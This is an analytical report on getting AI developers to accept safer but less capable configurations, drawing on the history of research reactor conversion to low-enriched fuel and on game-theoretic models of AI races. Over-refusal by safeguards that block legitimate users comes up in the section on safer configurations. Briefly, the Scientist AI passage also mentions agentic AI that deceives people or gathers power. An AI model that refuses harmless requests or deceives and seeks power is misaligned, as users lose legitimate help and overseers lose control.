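# Getting AI developers worldwide to adopt safer but less capable configurations: evidence from research reactor conversion

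## Research reactor fuel and safer AI configurations: the background

Research reactor conversion means replacing the weapons-usable uranium fuel in a research reactor with fuel that is far harder to turn into a weapon. The United States began an international programme for this in 1978, and dozens of reactors have since converted. Operators who switch to the safer fuel may have to accept worse reactor performance. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. Some ways of building or releasing an AI system lower the chance of serious harm but also make the system less capable, and a developer who adopts one may fall behind rivals who do not.

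The reactor effort has left nearly fifty years of records relevant to getting many independent operators to accept worse performance for a reduction in risk that mostly benefits others. Only some of these records concern engineering. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a review that the US Congress ordered, includes cases in which nontechnical factors dominated the decision to convert.

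### What research reactors do

A research reactor is built to make neutrons, the uncharged particles that fly out when uranium atoms split, whereas a power reactor is built to make heat for electricity. Research reactors generally produce no electricity. Many are at universities, where students and future plant operators train on them. Others make radioactive isotopes for hospitals, turn a trace of the atoms in silicon into phosphorus for high-power electronics, or test the metals and fuels that power stations will use. Some send beams of neutrons through tubes from the core to instruments that physicists and chemists use to study the structure of materials. Belgium's BR2 alone makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, the source of the most commonly used medical isotope, according to *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026).

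The main measure of a research reactor's usefulness is its neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a unit area each second. Isotope producers want a high flux because output rises with it. In the simplest case, output is proportional to flux, so 10% less flux means 10% less product. Some isotopes form only when an atom captures several neutrons in succession, and the National Academies explain that output of these isotopes rises with a higher power of the flux. For an isotope that takes two captures, 10% less flux would mean roughly 19% less product. Californium-252 takes more than two captures, and in 2016 only two reactors in the world, one in Tennessee and one in Russia, were making it.

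A higher neutron flux shortens materials tests. A steel part may have to last 60 years in a power station. A test reactor with 20 times the station's flux can deliver that 60-year dose in three years, while one with ten times the flux needs six. For researchers who use neutron beams, the quality of the data depends on how many neutrons they can direct at a sample. They need more neutrons now that research has moved to smaller samples, such as magnetic layers a few nanometres thick. Particle accelerators can supply neutrons for some of this work, but in 2016 the National Academies found no substitute that could cover all of it.

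On the other hand, a reactor can be used for training at almost any power level, so a teaching reactor that loses some flux remains almost as useful. The same fuel change is a much greater sacrifice for the operator of a reactor that a government built for its flux, because that reactor can no longer fully serve its purpose.

### Enrichment and the weapons risk

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Ordinary nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to up to about 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Much research reactor fuel was enriched to about 93%, while converted reactors typically use fuel enriched to 19.75%, just under the 20% threshold. The term for this fuel in recent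 US documents is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which covers the upper part of the LEU range, from roughly 5% to 20%. A conversion "from HEU to HALEU" is therefore the same change as a conversion from HEU to LEU in older documents.

HEU suits research reactors because it packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core, and a small core gives a high neutron flux. Between the first reactor in 1942 and the early 1960s, designers raised the flux nearly a billionfold, and HEU made much of that possible. The same concentration of uranium-235 makes HEU attractive to anyone who wants to build a nuclear weapon. Obtaining this material is one of the greatest barriers to building one. The National Academies point out that many research reactor sites are small, less well funded than military installations and often less well protected.

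LEU removes most of this danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, classes LEU as material that nobody can make into a nuclear explosive without "transmutation or further enrichment". A thief would also need an enrichment plant, which perhaps only a state could build and run. A state that already has one could enrich LEU further, so conversion leaves some risk.

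An enrichment level near 20% minimizes the combined appeal for weapons of the uranium in the fuel and the plutonium the reactor produces. Reactors using fuel of much lower enrichment produce more plutonium. The 20% threshold isn't physically sharp, but governments broadly agree on it, so a single number determines whether a given fuel counts as the safer kind. AI developers have no comparable number for deciding whether a configuration counts as safer.

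The drawback of LEU for the operator is that it contains less uranium-235. A gram of converted fuel holds about a fifth as much as a gram of 93% fuel, and the core cannot be made larger. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, Thomas Hanlon, a nuclear engineer at the IAEA, compared the problem to making an espresso of the usual strength with the same cup and the same water but fewer grains of coffee. Engineers compensate by packing more uranium into the same volume, and they found fuels dense enough for many reactors. Reactors whose flux is too high for these fuels are called high-performance reactors. They need even denser fuels, which must pass irradiation tests before a regulator will license them.

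Conversion programmes aim to end a reactor's use of HEU without closing it. According to the National Academies, they seek operators' cooperation through assurances or incentives meant to keep performance and operating costs from getting worse. The US programme's main approach has been to reduce what operators would lose by converting before asking them to convert, and it requires that a reactor's safety, performance and operations not suffer significantly from the change.

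### A short chronology

The United States first offered other countries research reactor fuel that was close to today's safer kind. At the 1955 Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva, it proposed exporting fuel enriched to 20%. In 1958 it began exporting highly enriched uranium (HEU) as well, mainly because reactors performed better on it. The later conversion programme was therefore partly reversing an earlier decision to favour performance.

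In 1978 the US Department of Energy started the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR) programme, at first for foreign reactors that ran on American fuel. The Soviet Union quietly set up a similar programme in 1980 for the reactors it had supplied abroad. By the mid-1980s the American programme also covered domestic reactors. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative absorbed the programme in 2004, amid new fears of nuclear terrorism, and extended it to reactors designed by other countries. The Office of Material Management and Minimization, part of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has run it since 2015.

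By the end of fiscal 2025 the programme had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The hardest cases have yet to convert. BR2's owner asked the Belgian regulator in April 2026 for permission to switch and hopes for approval in 2027. Its director told Dalton (2026), in *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel At Belgium's BR2*, that BR2 would be the first reactor to run on a high-performance LEU fuel. Germany's FRM II still runs on HEU, and the irradiation test of its new fuel is expected in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). HEU can also remain on site long after a reactor closes. Venezuela's only HEU-fuelled reactor stopped in the early 1990s, but the last of its HEU was not removed until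 this year, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

### Safer configurations of AI systems

A safer configuration here means a way of building, training, running or releasing an AI system that lowers risk but also reduces performance to some degree. This excludes safety measures that improve performance. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer, makes a model less harmful and much more useful. Developers adopt it without persuasion, so its adoption is little evidence of whether they would accept lower performance for the sake of safety.

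At each stage of a system's life, developers can choose safety measures that sacrifice more usefulness or revenue. Before training, a developer can filter the enormous collections of text that today's leading models learn from, for instance by removing material on dangerous pathogens. This makes the model less useful to an attacker, and probably to a biologist too. After training, a developer can add safeguards that refuse some requests, but these also block legitimate users when they mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. At release, a developer can restrict the strongest version to its own staff or vetted customers and offer everyone else something weaker. The restricted model keeps all its abilities, but the developer gives up sales.

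The fourth option is to build a different kind of system. Many current systems are agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would not act on its own. One part would form theories about the world, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The hope is that a system with no goals has no reason to deceive people or gather power. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect that for the foreseeable future such systems would be substantially less capable than models built in the usual way. They also doubt that leaving out agency removes all the danger, since people could still misuse a very capable question-answering system, and agency might emerge in it anyway.

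### The safety tax

The safety tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure. Many researchers call it the alignment tax, where alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of a rule against building AI systems more capable than those of 2010. The rule would be very safe, because systems like those cannot cause a catastrophe, but it would fail because so many people would gain by breaking it.

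Researchers who train models usually work with something narrower that they can measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

Both scores come from the same set of general tests. A model that scored 80 before and 76 after has a tax of four points, and one that improved has a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only losses in reasoning ability, so the tax is zero if reasoning stays the same or improves.

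There is some disagreement over whether the tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as a set of trade-offs that vary with the training method and the test, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The second approach seems better here, because if the tax were inevitable by definition, no engineering could reduce it, yet reactor engineers did reduce the performance loss from switching to safer fuel.

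Test scores also leave out much of what a developer gives up. Keeping the strongest model in-house has a tax of zero by the subtraction above, though it may lose the most revenue of the four options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on the race to build human-level AI, describes the tax as a burden of computation and time, which is closer to what a company worried about its rivals would count. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds the difficulty of fitting a measure into an existing training process, and claims that developers are more likely to adopt measures with a low tax. That is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

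Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The three least burdensome techniques shared almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than it appears to. The two most burdensome, including Scientist AI, avoided many of those weaknesses. Dung and Mai call the comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. If it is even roughly right, the measures that developers adopt most willingly may not be enough, and somebody will have to persuade them to accept more burdensome ones.

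### Matching the two cases

The table below pairs the reactor case with the AI case. Each pairing needs to be tested, and some may well fail.

Many countries with research reactors import their enriched fuel, from the United States, Russia or China among others, as Visualizing Energy's *Where are the world's nuclear research reactors?* describes. Few companies can make the finished LEU fuel. SCK CEN's *BR2 gets low enriched uranium fuel* names two main providers worldwide, BWX Technologies and Framatome, so an operator who falls out with one has few alternatives. Suppliers do not always push operators towards LEU, however. NNSA still provides research reactors with HEU as well as HALEU, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An AI developer likewise depends on whoever sells it advanced chips, and a company that builds its product on another firm's model depends on that firm.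 The dependence is weaker if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them.

| Role | Research reactors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to change | Reactor operator | AI developer |
| What that party may lose | Neutron flux | Capability, sales or time |
| Riskier configuration | HEU fuel | More capable system with fewer limits |
| Safer configuration | LEU fuel | Filtered data, refusals, restricted access, or a system that does not act on its own |
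| Who controls a vital input | Fuel supplier | Chip supplier or model supplier |
| Who gets most of the benefit | People who might suffer from a stolen or diverted weapon material | People whom a misused or uncontrolled system might harm |

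## Theory: when a developer will accept a less capable but safer system

A developer that cares only about its own results will adopt a safer configuration when

private cost < own share of the avoided harm + outside incentives

A developer has an incentive to accept a less capable but safer system when the private cost, called the safety tax, is smaller than its share of the avoided harm plus any outside incentives. The avoided harm is the damage an accident would do, multiplied by how much the safer system lowers the chance of one. Only part of that damage would fall on the developer. Outside incentives are subsidies for adopting, penalties for refusing, and any extra business that a safer product attracts. A reactor operator deciding whether to give up neutron flux faces the same comparison.

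### A worked example

Suppose five companies build similar AI systems, and a safety measure would cost each of them $10 million in lost sales. These numbers, like those in the table below, are illustrative. Each company that adopts the measure lowers the expected harm to the world by $30 million. Of that harm, $3 million would have fallen on each of the five companies and the other $15 million on the public.

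If all five companies adopt, they lose $50 million in total and the world avoids $150 million of harm. Each company gains even without counting the benefit to the public, because it gives up $10 million and bears $15 million less harm. But a company deciding alone would give up $10 million to spare itself only $3 million of harm. It benefits from its rivals' safety measures whether or not it adopts one itself, so none of the five adopts.

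| Change (amounts in $ million) | Private cost | Own share of avoided harm | Outside incentive | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Subsidy of 8 | 10 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Fine of 20, with a 50% chance of detection | 10 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Measure costs half as much | 5 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Measure costs a fifth as much | 2 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

Any subsidy above $7 million per company is enough, and it need not be money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The $20 million fine works only if the regulator catches more than 35% of the companies that refuse.

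Halving the cost of the measure reduces the subsidy needed from just over $7 million to just over $2 million, but does not by itself lead the developer to adopt it. Engineers could therefore make a measure cheaper for years with no visible effect on adoption until its cost falls below the threshold.

### Racing to the precipice

In a race, cutting safety can also decide who wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

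A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. On the other hand, it wins one time in n, and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

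s = μ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, they take full precautions. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, they take full precautions and the risk is zero.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A team that knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

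The result depends most on how much a team gains by cutting safety. When μ is large, skill matters far more than skimping on safety, and uninformed teams choose complete safety. Measured safety taxes matter to the theory because they indicate how much performance a developer would gain by leaving a safety measure out.

### Choosing between a powerful version and a safer one

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete over many periods, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, use the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states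 alike. By assumption, such a disaster is always worse than losing.

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning with the system it already has will risk using it. If the state catches up, it can reach the same performance with a version it understands better. A state that is too far behind to win, or that doesn't much mind losing, will wait.

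Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and their position influenced how often they chose the unsafe option. But a player in an experiment has far less at stake than a company or a state.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the idea of decisiveness. In a decisive race, a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and such races are usually more dangerous. The paper also finds that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, depending partly on how far apart the rivals turn out to be. So the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't hold for every race.

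### Why cheaper safety may not mean more safety

A developer can respond to an improvement in safety by taking more risk to gain performance. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and in their model it can leave the overall risk higher than it was before the improvement.

In one of their cases, with low enmity, what each state does depends on the chance that each use of its most capable version causes a disaster. Below about 17%, both states always use that version. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off using it. Above 20%, the leader holds off too, and if the two draw level they use only the weaker version. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back. If fear of a disaster was not restraining them to begin with, making the most capable version safer would reduce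 the overall risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder effect in a model of three competing AI companies. The chance of catastrophe starts at 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their speed, the chance would fall to 63%, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain. These improvements are still worth having in this model, but they reduce risk by less than an engineer would calculate without accounting for the change in speed.

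An operator could use a better LEU fuel to run a reactor at higher power, and the weapons risk would stay low because the fuel would still be LEU. AI differs in that a developer who responds to a safety improvement by making the system more capable may bring back the risk that the improvement removed.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, argues that even a very large danger would not make rivals stop.

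Two players race to deploy human-level AI. The leader pays an investment cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys when it is better off leading than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels.

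For example, if the winner takes everything (S = 0) and I = 10, π = 0.5, V = 60 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each player would rather deploy, even at a loss. If the catastrophe were twice as bad (D = 200), the leader would expect to lose 80 and the follower 100, and each would still deploy. A player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to go first, which gets stronger as D rises.

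*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In that model, when the market exceeds a certain size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty that only the leader pays. It appears in only one of the two lines, so it doesn't cancel. To match what is best for both players together, the penalty would have to be 2D. The paper acknowledges that nobody could post that much as collateral against global ruin, though a smaller penalty would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need a guaranteed share of about 45%.

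The argument depends most on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Neither payoff covers the case where both players hold back. In the example, each would then get zero, which is better than losing 30. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the decision before the race has begun in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to the later paper, they find that cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So the two papers disagree largely about whether a rival could still hold back.

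### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance problems

The five companies above are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing the safer configuration whatever the others do. In an assurance problem, each party wants to adopt it if the others do, but not otherwise.

The example becomes an assurance problem if any one unsafe system can cause the whole harm. The first four adoptions then prevent none of the $150 million in harm, and the fifth prevents all of it. If a company's four rivals have adopted, adopting costs it $10 million and saves it $15 million, its own share of the harm, so it adopts. If it expects even one holdout, it expects to spend $10 million and save nothing. Each company will therefore adopt without a subsidy if it has good evidence that the other four will too.

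Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race between states to build superhuman AI is a problem of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, works out when that is true. If a rival has paused, a state should pause too when

chance of disaster > 1 / (1 + k)

where k is how many times worse a disaster is than winning is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Below the threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an assurance problem. Two governments with different estimates of the danger could therefore disagree about which of the two they are in.

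*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) is stable, and racing at full speed regardless is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be stable. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced, which is still enough to make it race.

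In the intermediate range, pacing also requires firms to find out quickly when a rival cheats, because the longer a firm can hide a new model, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds. Knowing whether a rival is cheating can make a race safer, even if knowing how close the rival is makes it more dangerous.

One developer acting alone may achieve little. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same limit would lower it to 6%.

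### Predictions, and what the models cannot show

If the adoption inequality is right, we should expect operators with little to lose to convert first. Teaching reactors should therefore convert before high-performance ones, and AI developers should adopt measures that involve little loss well before they restrict their best models. Holdouts should switch when someone covers their loss or penalizes refusal. If many operators accepted large losses without compensation or the threat of penalties, the inequality is missing something important.

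How developers react to one another should help show which problem they face. Credible inspection should be enough to keep them to an agreement in an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma they should gradually abandon it unless someone pays them to comply or punishes them for leaving.

The models make conflicting predictions about accidents. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a limited disaster won't slow the race unless it leads to new liability or prize-sharing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint. Gan predicts that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, will not slow AI development.

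Reactor records are a much better test of the inequality than of the race models. An operator who converts loses roughly the same neutron flux whether or not other reactors convert, and no operator can win a prize that leaves the rest with nothing.

The numbers put into the models also have to come from elsewhere. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the extra risk from racing, down from 65%. Even the direction of an effect can depend on what a model includes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release too early to be first, but may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' mistakes. The post *information in risky technology races*, by researchers who build such models, warns readers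 not to rely heavily on any single model, including the researchers' own.

Finally, all these models treat a developer or a state as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. A research reactor's operator may answer to a university, a ministry and a regulator, and an AI company to its investors, its staff and a government. The theory can show what each of these parties would gain or lose, but not whose view will prevail.

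## Engineering tests: how new reactor fuels reduced the loss of performance

The main disadvantage of conversion for a research reactor operator is lost neutron flux. By the 1990s, engineers had a dense LEU fuel that kept this loss small in many medium-power reactors. The high-performance reactors have needed another 25 years of tests, and Belgium's BR2 is only now close to converting.

### The terms offered to operators

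In 1980 the many governments taking part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation agreed on what operators could reasonably be expected to accept when converting their reactors. Under the criterion, as quoted by the National Academies, safety margins and fuel reliability should be no lower than with HEU, and neither the loss of performance nor the rise in operating costs should be "more than marginal". The criterion does not define "marginal" numerically.

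The US programme later turned this into three conditions for a new fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel plates loaded into the core as one unit. The assembly must be qualified, meaning that it has passed irradiation tests and a regulator could license it. A commercial manufacturer must offer it for sale. It must also suit the particular reactor, which means that it lasts about as long as the HEU assembly, meets the safety criteria, and keeps performance and costs close enough to their previous levels for the reactor to still do its job.

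Under these terms, an operator can keep using HEU and still count as cooperating if no suitable fuel exists for its reactor. Agreeing to convert is therefore easy, and an operator's agreement in principle is weak evidence that it would accept a real loss. Under a similar offer, AI developers would be asked to adopt a safeguard only after it had passed tests, come onto the market and been shown to work on their own systems with little loss of performance.

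### Why the fuel has to hold more uranium

A reactor needs a minimum amount of uranium-235 to start up and to keep running until the next refuelling. The National Academies compare it to the petrol in a car's tank, which does not limit the car's speed but determines whether it starts and how far it goes. LEU contains much less uranium-235 per gram, so the operator needs more of it:

LEU needed per kg of HEU = (93 ÷ 19.75) × penalty = 4.7 × penalty

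An LEU core needs more uranium-235 than the HEU core it replaces because LEU contains far more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. Other elements in the new fuel can also absorb neutrons, and molybdenum captures about ten times as many as aluminium. If the operator also raises the reactor's power to recover lost flux, the core uses up uranium-235 faster and needs a larger stock. The National Academies estimate that these effects together multiply the uranium-235 requirement by 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor, so replacing each kilogram of HEU requires about 5.6 to 9.4 kg of LEU.

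Actual designs fall within this range. *U.S. High Performance Research Reactor Conversion Program* (Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues) describes the LEU designs for the American reactors that still run on HEU. Each fuel element would hold about nine times as much uranium as it does now in the University of Missouri's reactor, and about seven times as much in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

Enlarging the core to recover performance is difficult because beam tubes, experiments and the reflectors that send neutrons back into the core already sit at fixed positions around it. Cooling also limits the design. High-performance reactors remove heat by forcing water at high speed through narrow channels between the fuel plates, and engineers trust their safety calculations partly because they have decades of experience with channels of exactly that shape. If they keep the shape, they can keep most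 of the safety analysis.

The extra uranium therefore has to fit inside plates of roughly the same size. Each plate has a uranium-bearing layer, called the fuel meat, between two sheets of aluminium alloy. In most existing fuels, the meat is a dispersion of uranium compound particles in aluminium. Designers can fit in more uranium by using a denser compound, packing in more particles or making the meat thicker, but manufacturers have trouble once particles fill more than 50–55% of the meat. The last option is to replace the dispersion with a solid foil of uranium alloy, called monolithic fuel.

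### The fuels that worked first

When the conversion programme began, most plate-type reactors used one of two dispersion fuels, uranium aluminide or uranium oxide. Engineers first raised the uranium density of these fuels as far as possible, from 1.7 to 2.3 grams per cubic centimetre for aluminide and from 1.3 to 3.2 for oxide. They also raised the density of the uranium-zirconium hydride fuel in TRIGA reactors, a common American design, from 0.5 to 3.7.

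The programme then developed a new dispersion, uranium silicide, and qualified it at 4.8 grams per cubic centimetre. Many medium-power reactors converted using this fuel. Japan's Materials Testing Reactor began using LEU silicide in 1994, France's OSIRIS in 1997, the High Flux Reactor in the Netherlands in 2006, South Africa's SAFARI in 2009 and Poland's MARIA in 2012. The National Academies conclude that many reactors have converted with fuels up to this density without a significant effect on performance.

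| Fuel | Uranium density (g/cm³) | Position in 2016 | Reactors it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminide dispersion | 2.3 | Qualified | Those that need the least dense fuel |
| Oxide dispersion | 3.2 | Qualified | Those that need the least dense fuel |
| Silicide dispersion | 4.8 | Qualified and on sale | Many medium-power reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum dispersion | 8–8.5 | In testing | Most European high-performance reactors |
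| Uranium-molybdenum monolithic | Just over 15 | In testing | American high-performance reactors and Munich's FRM II |

Denser fuel can also improve performance instead of safety. The FRM II reactor in Munich runs on HEU in a silicide fuel that the US programme had developed to help reactors stop using HEU. This resembles risk compensation in the race models, where a developer uses a safety improvement to gain more capability. Better fuel made conversion possible but did not ensure that operators would use it to convert.

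### Why uranium-molybdenum took so long

By the late 1990s, the reactors not yet converted would have lost too much performance with silicide fuel. Engineers estimated that most of them needed 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. To reach even 6.5 grams with silicide, the particles would have to fill about 60% of the fuel meat, more than the manufacturing limit. The United States, France and several other countries chose alloys of uranium and molybdenum instead.

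The first tests went well. American researchers irradiated miniature fuel plates in Idaho. In a test called IRIS-1, French researchers irradiated full-sized plates in the OSIRIS reactor. The full-sized plates thickened by only about 70 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair, and confidence in the fuel was high.

In 2003, full-sized fuel plates failed in two tests at higher power, IRIS-2 in the OSIRIS reactor and FUTURE in the BR2 reactor. The plates bulged sharply in places, a fault known as pillowing. A bulge narrows the channel that carries cooling water, so a plate could overheat, break open and contaminate the reactor.

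When researchers re-examined some of the miniature plates, they found the same damage at an early stage, but those plates had been too small to bulge. IRIS-1 had succeeded partly because it ran at lower power and partly because its jagged fuel particles held the fuel meat together better than the round particles in the later tests. The fault had gone unnoticed through several successful experiments because none of them combined full size, high power and the type of particle that manufacturers would use. Similarly, the cost or benefit of an AI safeguard measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

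The cause in the FUTURE test was a reaction between the uranium-molybdenum particles and the surrounding aluminium, which left large voids. Researchers reduced the reaction by adding silicon to the aluminium or coating the particles. They tracked progress by fission density, the number of atoms that have split in each cubic centimetre of fuel, which indicates how much use the fuel has survived. In units of 10²¹ fissions per cubic centimetre, the results were:

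- plates in the 2003 tests failed below 2.5
- improved plates reached 4.5 in good condition
- swelling then accelerated between 4.7 and 5.0
- the four European reactors together needed a fuel that could reach 6.8

The improved fuel was good enough for one of the four reactors, the high-flux one at Grenoble in France, whose fuel is replaced after much less use. The later swelling seemed to have a different cause, inside the particles, so the fixes for the first fault could not stop it.

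The National Academies estimate that one experiment takes two to four years. Samples have to spend months in a reactor and then months more cooling before anyone can examine them, and more funding can't shorten the cooling because it depends on radioactive decay. A regulator may then need another one to three years. By 2016, finding and fixing the causes of the failures had taken more than a decade, and converting all the high-performance reactors was expected to take another 15 to 20 years.

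### The monolithic fuel

The United States chose the monolithic form because some of its reactors need more uranium than any dispersion fuel can hold. The first miniature plates also failed often, because the aluminium cladding came away from the foil. A thin layer of zirconium between the two solved the problem, and by 2016 the National Academies considered the evidence grounds for confidence in the fuel at very high burnup.

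More recent results support that judgement. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion*, report that in tests covering the first planned conversions, no plate failed until it had exceeded the maximum use possible for LEU fuel. Plates from a commercial manufacturer had shown no performance problems. The final qualification tests had begun, and tests of complete fuel assemblies were to follow. Converting the Advanced Test Reactor still required tests at higher power.

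Whether a manufacturer can produce the fuel at an acceptable price is less certain. In 2014 BWX Technologies, which makes the American reactors' fuel, estimated how much more an LEU assembly would cost to fabricate than an HEU one:

| Reactor | Estimated change in fabrication cost |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 5% lower |
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | 1% lower |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 20% higher |
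| University of Missouri | 28% higher |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Oak Ridge | 81% higher |

An 81% increase seems more than marginal. The lower figures aren't very reassuring either, because the estimates left out the costs of the alloy, shipping, waste and converting the production line. They also assumed that the factory would reject no more plates than it did with HEU fuel, which nobody had shown. Reactor operators worldwide told the National Academies they were worried about the price.

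The price an operator pays for fuel also depends on which fuel other operators choose, although the flux it loses by converting does not. The Idaho and Oak Ridge reactors accounted for more than 80% of the manufacturer's commercial research reactor fuel. If neither used the monolithic fuel, the National Academies expected the price per plate for the other three reactors to rise dramatically. Oak Ridge has since chosen a silicide fuel, according to Wilson and colleagues' 2024 update, so fewer reactors will share the fixed costs of the monolithic line. Something similar could happen with an AI safeguard that is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, because each additional adopter would lower the cost for the rest.

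### How much flux is lost, and how reactors can recover it

A high-performance reactor that switches from 93% enriched fuel to the monolithic LEU fuel typically loses about 15% of its neutron flux if its engineers do nothing to compensate, according to Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues' overview of the American designs. The loss would occur even with perfectly made fuel, because it comes mainly from the additional uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons that would otherwise reach the experiments.

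The simplest remedy is more power, because flux rises in proportion to it. To cancel a 15% loss, a reactor needs 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times its former power, or 18% more. The plans for three of the American reactors are close to that figure:

| Reactor | Power with HEU | Planned power with LEU | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 6 MW | 7 MW | 17% |
| University of Missouri | 10 MW | 12 MW | 20% |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Oak Ridge | 85 MW | 100 MW | 18% |

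The 100 MW figure for Oak Ridge's reactor was based on a monolithic fuel design, before the reactor's managers turned to silicide. Running at 100 MW would have returned the reactor to the power it ran at before a shutdown and restart in the late 1980s.

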